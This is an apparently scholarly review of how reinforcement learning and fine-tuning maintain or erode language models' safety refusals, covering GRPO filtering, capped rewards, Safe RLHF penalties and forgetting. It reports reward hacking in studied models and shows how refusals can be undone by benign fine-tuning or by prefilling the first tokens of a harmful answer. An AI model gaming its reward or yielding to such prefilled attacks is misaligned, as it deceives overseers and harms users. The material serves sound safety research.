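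Plain GRPO keeps prompts that always succeed in the training data. Each time one comes up, the model writes a full group of answers, which tests whether it still succeeds. If one answer fails, training corrects the model in the same step. Developers dislike the time this takes. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that sampling answers took about half the time of each training step. The test can also come too late because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that trains in epochs doesn't return to a prompt until the next epoch.

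*DAPO* (2025), a training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a technique called dynamic sampling. The program draws prompts, samples 16 answers to each, scores them and discards any group that is all correct or all wrong, because those groups give no training signal. It repeats this until it has a batch of 512 mixed groups, and only then updates the weights. Adding this step raised the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

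*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of middling difficulty and preserves no signal for those the model can already solve. But the discarded groups had no reward gradient to lose. A mastered prompt also returns to the batch as soon as one of its 16 answers fails. Dynamic sampling may even check mastered prompts more often, because if 60% of groups give no signal, the program has to draw 2.5 times as many prompts for each update and so gets through the dataset in fewer updates.

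Difficulty filters are the greater risk, because they can stop a prompt from being checked again. Some developers apply one before training starts. For the reasoning model *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the developers kept mathematics problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts. In their earlier trials, rewards barely improved without such a filter. Lambert gives a success rate of 20% to 80% as a common range for keeping problems. A harmful request that the starting model refuses 99% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the INTELLECT-2 filter. At a 90% refusal rate, the chance would still be only about 0.5%. A developer who applied such a rule to a mixed dataset would remove nearly all the requests the model already handles safely, and those requests would not return even if the model later began to mishandle them.

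Filters that run during training vary in how final they are:

- *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests pass-rate limits such as 20% and 80%. With groups of eight, a prompt with seven refusals and one harmful answer is above the upper limit, so the filter discards the very group that contains the slip. At a refusal rate of 90%, only 19% of groups would get through, against 57% under dynamic sampling.
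- In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), the developers filter by pass rate before training, then filter the remaining data again using intermediate versions of the model. A prompt can therefore drop out partway through the run, after the model has learned it.
- Another method, GRESO, saves the cost of sampling by predicting from a prompt's history that its group will be silent and skipping it. Le and colleagues describe the skipping as probabilistic, so a mastered prompt may still come up now and then.

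A model's past results on a prompt often fail to predict its current ones. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a filter that first selects prompts by past results and then tests them with a fresh check. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were easy, so the paper calls historical information unreliable. Letting these prompts through the first stage wasted only computing time, and the fresh check caught them. The opposite mistake, skipping a prompt because the model used to get it right, would go unnoticed because the model generates no new answers to that prompt.

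*MiMo* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, found that removing problems once the model solved them perfectly made the updates unstable. It instead moved those problems into a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%. The instability doesn't prove that the model was forgetting the removed problems, since training on batches of only hard problems might be unstable for other reasons. Still, a pool like this takes little extra compute to keep checking mastered prompts, and it could hold harmful requests as easily as mathematics problems.

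### Harmful answers the model almost never writes

Training on a prompt may give no signal against a rare harmful answer, because the model may never produce that answer during training. At a 99% refusal rate, the model must write 69 answers to have an even chance of producing at least one failure. At 99.99%, it must write about 6,900. If a failure occurs once in a million answers and training samples eight answers each time it visits the prompt, the failure would appear about once every 125,000 visits. It would still occur about a thousand times in a billion uses.

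The problem affects all on-policy training, which uses answers the current model has just written. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples that answer. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other answers gain probability or the model generalises from similar bad answers.

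Researchers trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Answers were at most two tokens long, so the total probability of answers containing a listed bad word could be calculated exactly. Two standard methods cut this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the bad answers had become too rare to sample. Identical rewards are unlikely to explain the plateau, since the classifier gave graded scores.

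Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers that the main model might still give. It then trains the main model to make those answers less likely, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the toy experiment, the probability of bad answers kept falling to a much lower level, with almost no difference in average reward. Each step needs twice as many samples, so the researchers allowed RePULSe half as many updates as the other methods. In effect, RePULSe gives reinforcement learning a continuing supply of bad answers as the model improves, which a preference dataset already has.

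### Restoring a gradient when every answer is correct

Several methods keep sampling from the model itself but change the advantage so that a group of eight refusals gives a training signal. These methods have been tested mainly on mathematics, so their effect on refusals has to be worked out from the formulas.

The simplest is the sign advantage, which Nie and colleagues analysed:

A = 2r − 1

The sign advantage gives each correct answer +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. When all eight answers refuse, training makes all eight more probable, but at a 99% refusal rate most of the probability they gain must come from other refusals, because harmful answers have only 1%. In the simplified model behind the table, where p is the refusal rate, a group of eight refusals pushes up the log-odds of refusing by 1 − p, or 0.01, compared with 0.33 for a GRPO group with one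 harmful answer. Averaged over all groups, the push is 0.020 with the sign advantage and 0.026 with GRPO. By this calculation, the sign advantage makes the push steadier but no stronger. In a real language model, much of the update would go into favouring particular wordings.

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, gives each token in an all-correct group its own advantage:

A = α H

Here α is a constant and H is the token's entropy, which measures how undecided the model was when it chose the token. Le and colleagues wanted to reinforce the pivotal steps of a mathematical argument more than its routine phrases. In a refusal, the pivotal step is likely to be an early token that commits the model to declining or helping. If the model gives declining a 99% chance at that token and helping 1%, the entropy is 0.056, compared with 0.69 for an even choice. At 99.99% it is 0.001. RL-ZVP's reinforcement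 therefore also weakens when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it may put more weight on incidental choices of wording later in the answer. It can still help catch drift, because if declining slips from 99% to 90%, the entropy at that token rises about sixfold, and RL-ZVP reinforces a refusal more strongly even if no harmful answer turns up in the sample.

A historical baseline replaces the group's mean with the prompt's own record. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, sample one answer per prompt and set

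A = r − v

where v is a running estimate of the prompt's success rate. The estimate discounts old results faster when the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. With v at 0.99, a refusal gets +0.01 and a harmful answer gets −0.99, so a single failure produces a strong correction without other answers to compare it with. But a prompt with a perfect record has v at or near 1, and further successes then earn next to nothing.

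Xu and Ding then subtract the average advantage of the whole batch. If other prompts are improving quickly, that average is positive, and a correct answer to a mastered prompt can end up with a negative advantage. This adds noise, though it shouldn't push the refusal rate consistently in either direction. They also sample uncertain prompts more often, with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so a prompt with a perfect record still comes up about an eleventh as often as one the model solves half the time.

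Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, keep the group but estimate its success rate cautiously, as (c + 1) / (n + 2) for c correct answers out of n. Eight refusals out of eight give an estimate of 0.9, so each refusal has an advantage of 0.1 before any rescaling. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes a related method that creates contrast in a uniform group by adding invented reward values, without sampling more answers.

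None of these changes to the advantage produces a harmful answer for training to push down, but a change in sampling can. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, according to each prompt's history. If a single token decides whether the model refuses or helps, and the odds favour refusal 99 to 1, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the odds to about 10 to 1. The share of groups of eight answers that give no signal then falls from 92% to 46%, and the mixed groups contain harmful answers that the model wrote itself.

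## Capped rewards and safety constraints that switch off

Developers can also build saturation into the reward. A capped reward levels off once an answer is good enough, so making a clear refusal clearer adds almost no reward. Similarly, a safety constraint penalises harm only while the model's average harm score is above a limit. Otherwise, training can focus on helpfulness.

### Rewards that level off

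In much of reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on human preference pairs scores each answer. The gap between two scores works like DPO's margin. If a refusal scores 4 points more than a robbery plan, the reward model predicts that a rater would prefer the refusal with probability σ(4), or 98%. Adding the same number to every answer's score changes none of these predictions, so the scale has no natural point at which an answer becomes good enough.

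Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, created such a point by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. They count an answer as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The reward model puts the probability of that at σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref the reference's. Their reward is the logarithm of this probability:

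u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm follows from the KL penalty. If training maximises u minus γ times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(u/γ)

When γ is 1, exp(u/γ) is the probability that the answer is good, so training reweights the starting model's answers by that probability. An answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time gets only about 1% more weight than one that beats it 99% of the time. With raw scores, it would get about ten times as much weight.

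The table shows how much more reward the better of two answers receives. Scores are relative to the reference, and the last column uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, +5 | Refusal, +4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refusal, +4 | Robbery plan, −4 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| Robbery plan, −4 | More harmful plan, −5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

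Both transformations give any two clear refusals nearly the same reward, but they still reward refusing much more than helping, so a model that occasionally writes a robbery plan during training is still heavily penalized for it. The plain sigmoid also flattens the harmful end of the scale, so a model that always writes robbery plans gets little extra reward for making them less harmful.

GRPO can undo a cap on rewards because it rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers in a group are refusals, the rescaling makes even reward differences of 0.01 affect training as much as large ones would. The cap works as intended only if one of the eight answers gives a plan instead of refusing, or if the training method doesn't rescale rewards separately for each prompt.

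The point at which the reward levels off depends largely on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. Improving an answer that is exactly at the reference still adds half the full reward for improvement, so the reward for a plain refusal has not yet levelled off.

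If the reference is too low, training saturates early. Suppose a clean refusal scores 4, and a refusal that reveals a useful detail about the bank's alarm scores 1. With the reference at 3, the clean refusal gets 1.8 more reward. With the reference at −3, it gets only 0.02 more, so training barely discourages the detail. If the reference is too high, the transformation becomes a straight line and has no effect. When Wang and colleagues set the reference to zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw scores.

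They also trained one model for both helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the two transformed rewards. Lowering the reference for one goal makes that goal's reward saturate sooner and shifts training towards the other. The harmlessness reference therefore partly determines how far training strengthens refusals before shifting towards helpfulness.

### The case for a cap

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, is the main reason to stop rewarding behaviour that is already good. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced a severe case in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a critic. When they used raw scores as the reward, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. When asked for an introductory slide on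 microchips in aerospace, the model wrote of "silicon's sacred architectural realm".

Their capped reward, called Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over ten reference answers from the starting model. After one pass through the data, a judge model compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
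|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% is strong evidence for bounding the reward, but weaker evidence for saturation. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum did almost as well as PAR, even though this rescaling is linear and doesn't flatten for good answers. Saturation mattered more in a second pass, when the rescaled reward's win rate fell and PAR's held up. A KL penalty ten times as strong also reduced the hacking, so capping the reward is not the only remedy.

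Fu and colleagues also found evidence to support where they set the cap. The reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality.

The benefit varied between models. In a further test on requests for help, raw-score PPO collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable on both. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse under either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO, where Qwen's final win rate was 81% with PAR and 84% with raw scores. Even where PAR helped, it did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly gave developers longer to stop training before the answers got worse.

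Reward hacking affects safety training too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded harmlessness with raw scores, the model increasingly told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, regardless of what they had asked. The log-sigmoid reward reduced this substantially. Continuing to reward refusals to make them sturdier may instead teach the model a stock phrase that the reward model scores highly.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, separated the effect of saturating the reward for good answers from the effect of penalising bad answers more. Above a threshold, their harmlessness reward grows only logarithmically, and below it the reward falls twice as steeply as the raw score. The resulting model won 75% of harmlessness comparisons with an ordinary model, excluding ties, and 52%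 of helpfulness comparisons. Removing the logarithmic flattening made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. Removing the steeper penalty made it much less helpful, because it began dodging questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from the steeper penalty for bad answers.

A cap could still leave refusals with a small margin over harmful answers. Under the formula for π*, training can raise the log-odds of a refusal over a plan by at most the difference in their rewards divided by γ. For the refusal and plan in the first table, the log-sigmoid halves that maximum. But developers often choose a γ so small that the maximum hardly matters. With Fu and colleagues' value of 0.005, even the sigmoid's reward difference of 0.96 allows an increase of 192. A small margin is more likely to come from stopping training early or sampling too few harmful answers to learn from.

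### A penalty that rises and falls

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two scoring models, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A positive cost means a harmful answer and a negative cost a harmless one. Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but guaranteeing that for every possible answer is difficult, so they limited the average:

maximise J_R = E[R(y, x)] subject to J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

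The constant d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues used 0 in their first round of training and 3 in the next two, which requires an average cost of −3 or lower. They then combined the two goals into one:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ J_C]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty on harm. The training program alternates between updating the weights and updating λ:

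ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C

where α is a step size. The program also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so reducing harm gets half the weight when λ is 1 and 9% when λ is 0.1.

Suppose the model helps too many would-be bank robbers. J_C is positive, so λ rises with each update, and the growing penalty makes refusals more likely. Once the average cost drops below the limit, J_C turns negative and λ shrinks, so helpfulness dominates the updates again. If training for helpfulness makes the model more willing to help robbers, the average cost rises above the limit again and the cycle repeats.

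Human raters judged 53.08% of the starting model Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

A simple model shows what the multiplier measures. Suppose helpfulness training raises the average cost at a rate a, and the penalty lowers it at a rate bλ:

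dJ_C/dt = a − bλ

The cost stays constant when λ = a/b. If the multiplier λ settles well above zero, the rest of training is still pushing the model towards harm and only the penalty prevents it. If λ reaches zero and the cost still doesn't rise, the rest of training is no longer pushing the model towards harm.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to models that take images as well as text, and reports a training curve of the second kind. Ordinary updates to the multiplier λ could make these models collapse, so the paper keeps λ between zero and an upper bound. Early in the run, the model broke the safety limit and λ rose quickly to the upper bound. It stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then oscillated as the cost hovered near the limit. Finally, λ declined to zero while reward and cost levelled off, and the probability of unsafe answers kept falling.

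The behaviour did not decay after the safety penalty faded away, which counts against within-run drift, at least for that run and for safety on average. The safety margin may still be small, however, because a constraint stops making the model safer once the model meets it. On Ji and colleagues' own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 57.9% of safety comparisons with its original version after this training, compared with 95.7% when trained on safety scores alone. The constrained model also won 77.0% of helpfulness comparisons, and the safety penalty fades early to allow such gains.

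### How quickly the penalty returns

If refusals become less reliable after λ has fallen, λ has to grow back before the penalty can correct them. Dai and colleagues' update multiplies each change in ln λ by λ, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. With α at 0.01 and J_C at 1, λ takes about 100 updates to go from 0.5 to 1, but about 900 from 0.1 to 1. Ji and colleagues' version adds α times the violation directly to λ, so λ rises as fast from zero as from any other value.

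Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the delay with a rectified penalty:

maximise J_R − λ max(J_C, 0)

The penalty is weighted by a fixed multiplier, λ. Its gradient is zero while the average cost is within the limit and returns at full strength as soon as the cost exceeds it. Like a hinge loss, the penalty can hold a behaviour at its threshold but does not build a safety margin. It is also hard to choose a good value for λ. With λ at 30, every answer in one test was within the safe range, but the penalty also suppressed many borderline answers that were safe and useful.

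Human judges preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF's in 59.5% of harmlessness comparisons and 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Pandit and colleagues replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison can't show how much the new penalty contributed.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation to the multiplier's being a running total of past violations. The total keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it is too large, so the cost overshoots. They borrowed a remedy from engineering, proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control:

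λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (kept at zero or above), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are constants. In tests on simulated robots, the K_P term damped most of the oscillation and the K_D term prevented overshoot.

The K_D term can act before the model breaks the limit. For example, with K_P = 0.25, K_D = 1 and a running total of zero, λ is 0.25 when the cost is 1 below the limit but has just risen by 0.5. A language model whose refusals were weakening would then receive a correction while it still met its safety target. Neither the rectified penalty nor the ordinary multiplier update responds to this kind of decline.

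### What the average leaves unwatched

All these constraints apply to an average, so the model can meet them while some kinds of refusal weaken. Dai and colleagues sort harm into 14 categories. Suppose each category has equal weight, 13 have an average cost of −4, and the model has begun to help with financial crime, where the average cost is +8. The overall average is −3.1, which still meets the strict limit of −3, so λ keeps falling. If the other 13 categories improve to −5, financial crime could rise to +23 without breaking the limit. The training prompts also include ordinary requests unrelated to safety, which further reduce each harm category's weight in the average.

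Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint also holds only on average. The mathematical framework behind these methods allows several constraints, so a developer could give each category its own limit and multiplier. The estimate for each category would then rely on fewer answers and be noisier. A rare hazard might still go unnoticed, since the program can measure harm only on the prompts it samples.

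The program monitors the average cost only during the training run, when a multiplier (λ) at zero can rise again. The multiplier is part of the training program, not the model's weights, so a customer who fine-tunes the finished model on school arithmetic has no λ, and usually no cost model or harmful prompts either. A final λ of zero is reassuring about the developer's helpfulness data, but the customer's data may pull the model in a different direction.

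## How training on other data wears down a behaviour

A model uses the same weights to refuse to help with a bank robbery and to solve arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning it on arithmetic therefore changes weights that the refusal depends on, which can make the refusal weaker or stronger. Researchers call the harmful effect interference and the helpful one transfer.

### What one step does to an old answer

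Let m be the margin of the refusal over the robbery plan, and L_new the loss on a batch of arithmetic. A training step moves the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the step size, or learning rate. If the step is small, the margin changes by approximately

Δm ≈ −η ∇L_new · ∇m

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If a model had only two weights, with ∇L_new = (2, −1) and ∇m = (1, 0.5), the inner product would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a step size of 0.01 would lower the margin by 0.015. Lowering the first weight improves the arithmetic but weakens the refusal. Raising the second weight improves both, which offsets a quarter of the margin lost through the first. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) builds a training method on this idea, which favours sharing weights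 between examples whose gradients agree and keeping weights separate where the gradients conflict.

The formula explains how a satisfied example can drift. Its loss has little or no gradient, but its margin still has one, so training on other data can still change the margin. The drift is harder to notice because the loss is nearly flat. When the margin falls from 5 to 4, DPO's loss rises by about 0.01, compared with 0.38 when the margin falls from 1 to 0.

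Later training does not favour weights that serve both purposes. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that this can do lasting harm. In their simplified model, for some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning ends a fixed distance short of the best compromise, however long each stage runs. In their toy example, some weights suited both goals, but training in sequence missed them. The proof shows only that such datasets exist, so we can't tell from it whether refusals and arithmetic are such a pair.

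### Where the approximation fails

The formula approximates the change in the margin over a step as linear. Its error grows with the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times as large makes the predicted change ten times as large and the error roughly a hundred times as large.

It also assumes that the step follows the gradient, but Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. If ∇L_new = (−1, 0.1) and ∇m = (1, 10), the inner product is zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the margin unchanged. Adam raises the first weight by η and lowers the second by η, so the margin falls by 9η.

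Curvature matters more over a long run. A developer might try to protect refusals by removing, from each arithmetic update, the part that lies along the refusals' gradient. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that this projection removes forgetting only to first order. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied what remains. If g is the arithmetic gradient at the start and H is the matrix describing how that gradient changes as the weights move, then after training for a time t the weights have moved by about

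−t g + (t²/2) H g

Suppose refusals depend on a small set of sensitive directions, and g is perpendicular to all of them. The first term is then harmless, but the second may still point partly into those directions, and that part of the movement grows as t². Springer and colleagues assume that safety training had reached its optimum, where the damage grows with the square of the distance moved along the sensitive directions, so the damage grows as t⁴. Training for twice as long multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the update had pointed into those directions from the start.

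Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but one condition is that H g points into the sensitive directions, which they didn't measure because it would have taken too much computation. The law also covers only the early part of training. Their experiments instead measured how far finished models had moved in the sensitive directions. When they fine-tuned all the weights, this overlap was larger for the more harmful datasets, with one exception. With LoRA, a lighter method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the overlap did not clearly indicate how harmful a dataset was. The results support the idea that a few directions matter a great deal, but they don't test the fourth power.

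Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* that earlier preference margins changed even though the new gradients were nearly perpendicular to those of the old objective. The curvature of the loss could explain this, as could many small overlaps between the gradients adding up over a training run.

### Protecting the important weights

The problem predates language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described "catastrophic interference" in small neural networks. A network that had learned to add one to single digits lost nearly all of that ability while learning to add two.

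Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It lets unimportant weights move freely and holds important ones near their old values. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss as

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old training, λ sets the overall strength, and F_i is the weight's importance. F_i is an entry of the Fisher information, calculated by squaring the gradient of the old answers' log-probability with respect to that weight and averaging over examples.

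This measure becomes very small for behaviours that a model has learned well. Suppose the model either refuses, with probability p, or helps. The gradient of log p is then 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds of refusing. The measure squares this gradient, which gives a factor of 10⁻⁴ at a 99% refusal rate and 10⁻⁸ at 99.99%. EWC would therefore treat the more reliable refusal as 10,000 times less important, even if its log-odds were just as easy to move. The ratio is about 100 if the program computes the gradient on answers sampled from the model, rather than only on refusals. A larger λ can make up for this if there is only one behaviour to protect, but if there are several, the most reliable ones get the least protection.

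The same arithmetic complicates a finding in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which measured Fisher information on refusals at several stages of training. Safety training lowered the peak values about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the peak in one part of the last layer by a factor of 11, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* attributes the fragility to this sharpening. But any refusal that becomes less probable acquires larger gradients, so some of the sharpening may result from the loss of refusals. That loss can't explain all the changes, since the middle layers kept getting flatter.

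*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) tested the Lie bracket, which uses curvature directly to measure how much the outcome of two training steps depends on their order. On three image datasets, it predicted the slow forgetting of well-learned tasks better than EWC's penalty, with rank correlations 0.23 to 0.41 higher. It failed when the network had only half learned the old task, because the old loss still had a sizeable gradient. This pattern is expected if curvature dominates changes in loss on satisfied examples. It is unknown whether the result carries over from small image tasks to refusals.

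### A toy model of drift

As a hypothetical example, suppose training on arithmetic lowers a refusal's margin by 0.01 at every step. With no safety data in the mix, a margin of 1 would reach zero after 100 steps and a margin of 5 after 500.

Now suppose every step also includes the refusal example, which can raise the margin by at most 0.1 per step. Under DPO's logistic loss, the margin settles at about 2.2, where the example raises it as much as the other data lowers it. If the margin starts at 5, the example barely raises it at first. The margin takes about 260 steps to fall to 3, compared with 200 without safety data.

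A hinge loss with a threshold of 5 keeps the margin at about 5 and is active in only about one step in ten.

The next table varies how often the refusal example appears, and gives the margin at which each loss settles.

| Steps that include the refusal | Logistic loss | Hinge loss, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2.2 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | keeps falling | keeps falling |
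| None | keeps falling | keeps falling |

So a hinge loss, which switches off completely, can protect a behaviour better than the logistic loss, which never quite does, as long as the examples stay in the training data and the hinge's threshold is high. With a threshold of only 1, the hinge would do worse than the logistic loss when every step includes the refusal. If the examples are too rare, neither loss can maintain the margin, and if they are absent, only the starting margin matters.

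Real safety examples may have a much stronger effect than the toy ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten of them were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples.

### Why equal margins may not last equally long

The least realistic part of the toy model is its constant drift. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved an upper limit on how much one step can raise the loss on old material:

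increase in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L_new + C₂ η² L_new

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit is highest when the model predicts the new data badly, which is usually at the start of fine-tuning. An upper limit doesn't prove that the early steps do the most harm, so Prashant and colleagues tested the idea by lowering the learning rate whenever the loss was high. They taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5% accuracy on the new facts but lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. The adaptive schedule reached 83.3% with no drop in the average score. A small fixed learning rate also reduced forgetting, but accuracy reached only 65.8%. The benchmarks measure reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, so the effect on refusals still has to be tested.

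The direction of the drift matters as well as its size. Springer and colleagues calculated that if fine-tuning moved a model's n weights in a random direction, about d/n of the squared movement would fall in the d sensitive directions. For 100 sensitive directions in a model with eight billion weights, that is one part in 80 million, far too little to explain the losses researchers observe. Arithmetic answers and refusals must therefore have something in common that steers the updates towards the sensitive directions. One candidate is the opening of the answer, since a model that learns to start every reply by doing the task also learns not to start with "I can't". Training on the benign examples whose gradients conflict least with safety reduces the damage but leaves much of it, according to *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

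A margin that is twice as large may not last twice as long, even under the same drift in the weights. Suppose the margin is the product of two weights, as it might be in a two-layer network. Doubling both weights from 1 to 2 raises the margin from 1 to 4, but it also doubles each weight's influence on the margin, so a step of the same size reduces the margin about twice as much at first. The margin is four times as large but lasts only about twice as long. In a sharp solution, where small changes in the weights have large effects, a wide margin can disappear quickly, which is why some researchers train for flatter solutions.

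### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

A margin adds up evidence from every token of an answer, but the first few tokens may decide whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem shallow safety alignment. The researchers found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing its weights.

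Qi and colleagues also gave the safety-trained model the first few tokens of a harmful answer. It went on to give harmful content 42% of the time when given five tokens and 56% of the time when given twenty. Safety training had changed the model's token probabilities mostly at the start of its answers and had left later ones close to the base model's.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to the gradient. A base model that has started a refusal tends to finish it, so the later tokens are already probable before safety training begins and are, in effect, satisfied from the outset. They contribute little to the gradient, which concentrates on the tokens that open the refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the middle of, say, a robbery plan, and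 training can't penalise text the model never writes.

Two models with the same margin could therefore differ greatly in how long their refusals last. A customer who trains a model to begin every reply helpfully may remove its whole margin at once if that margin is all in the opening token. A model still has most of its margin after the opening changes if training has made every part of the robbery plan less likely.

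Qi and colleagues tested the importance of the opening by protecting it during later fine-tuning. They multiplied the gradient of each token y_t in the new data by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π_aligned(y_t) − log π(y_t)])

where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning and π is the current one. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more probable. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner, and the researchers used larger values for the first five tokens. This is a saturating objective too, but one that acts on the customer's data.

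| Later fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful compliance, ordinary | Harmful compliance, protected opening | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The model's harmful compliance rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning. Protecting the opening of its responses prevented most of the increase, and on two of the tasks this reduced performance only slightly. But Gemma-1.1-7B, whose safety training was also shallow, kept a harmful compliance rate below 3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same three datasets. Fine-tuning on benign data therefore doesn't always remove shallow refusals, even though they are easy to remove.

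*When Safety Routing Breaks* examined a model's layers as it produced its first token. After benign fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose earlier and higher. The refusal signal was still present but weaker than the compliance signal, which agrees with the probe results of Cao and colleagues. The paper also copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the original refusal margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because so little computation follows the last layer that copying its state would nearly determine the output wherever the damage lay.

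Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged DPO suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at tokens 20 to 100. Qi and colleagues deepened a model's refusals by training it on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This model also lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on benign data.

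### Whether models spring back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation called elasticity. They argue that a model most strongly retains what it learned from its largest dataset. On this account, because pretraining data vastly outnumber safety data, later fine-tuning of almost any kind lets the model return towards its pretrained behaviour.

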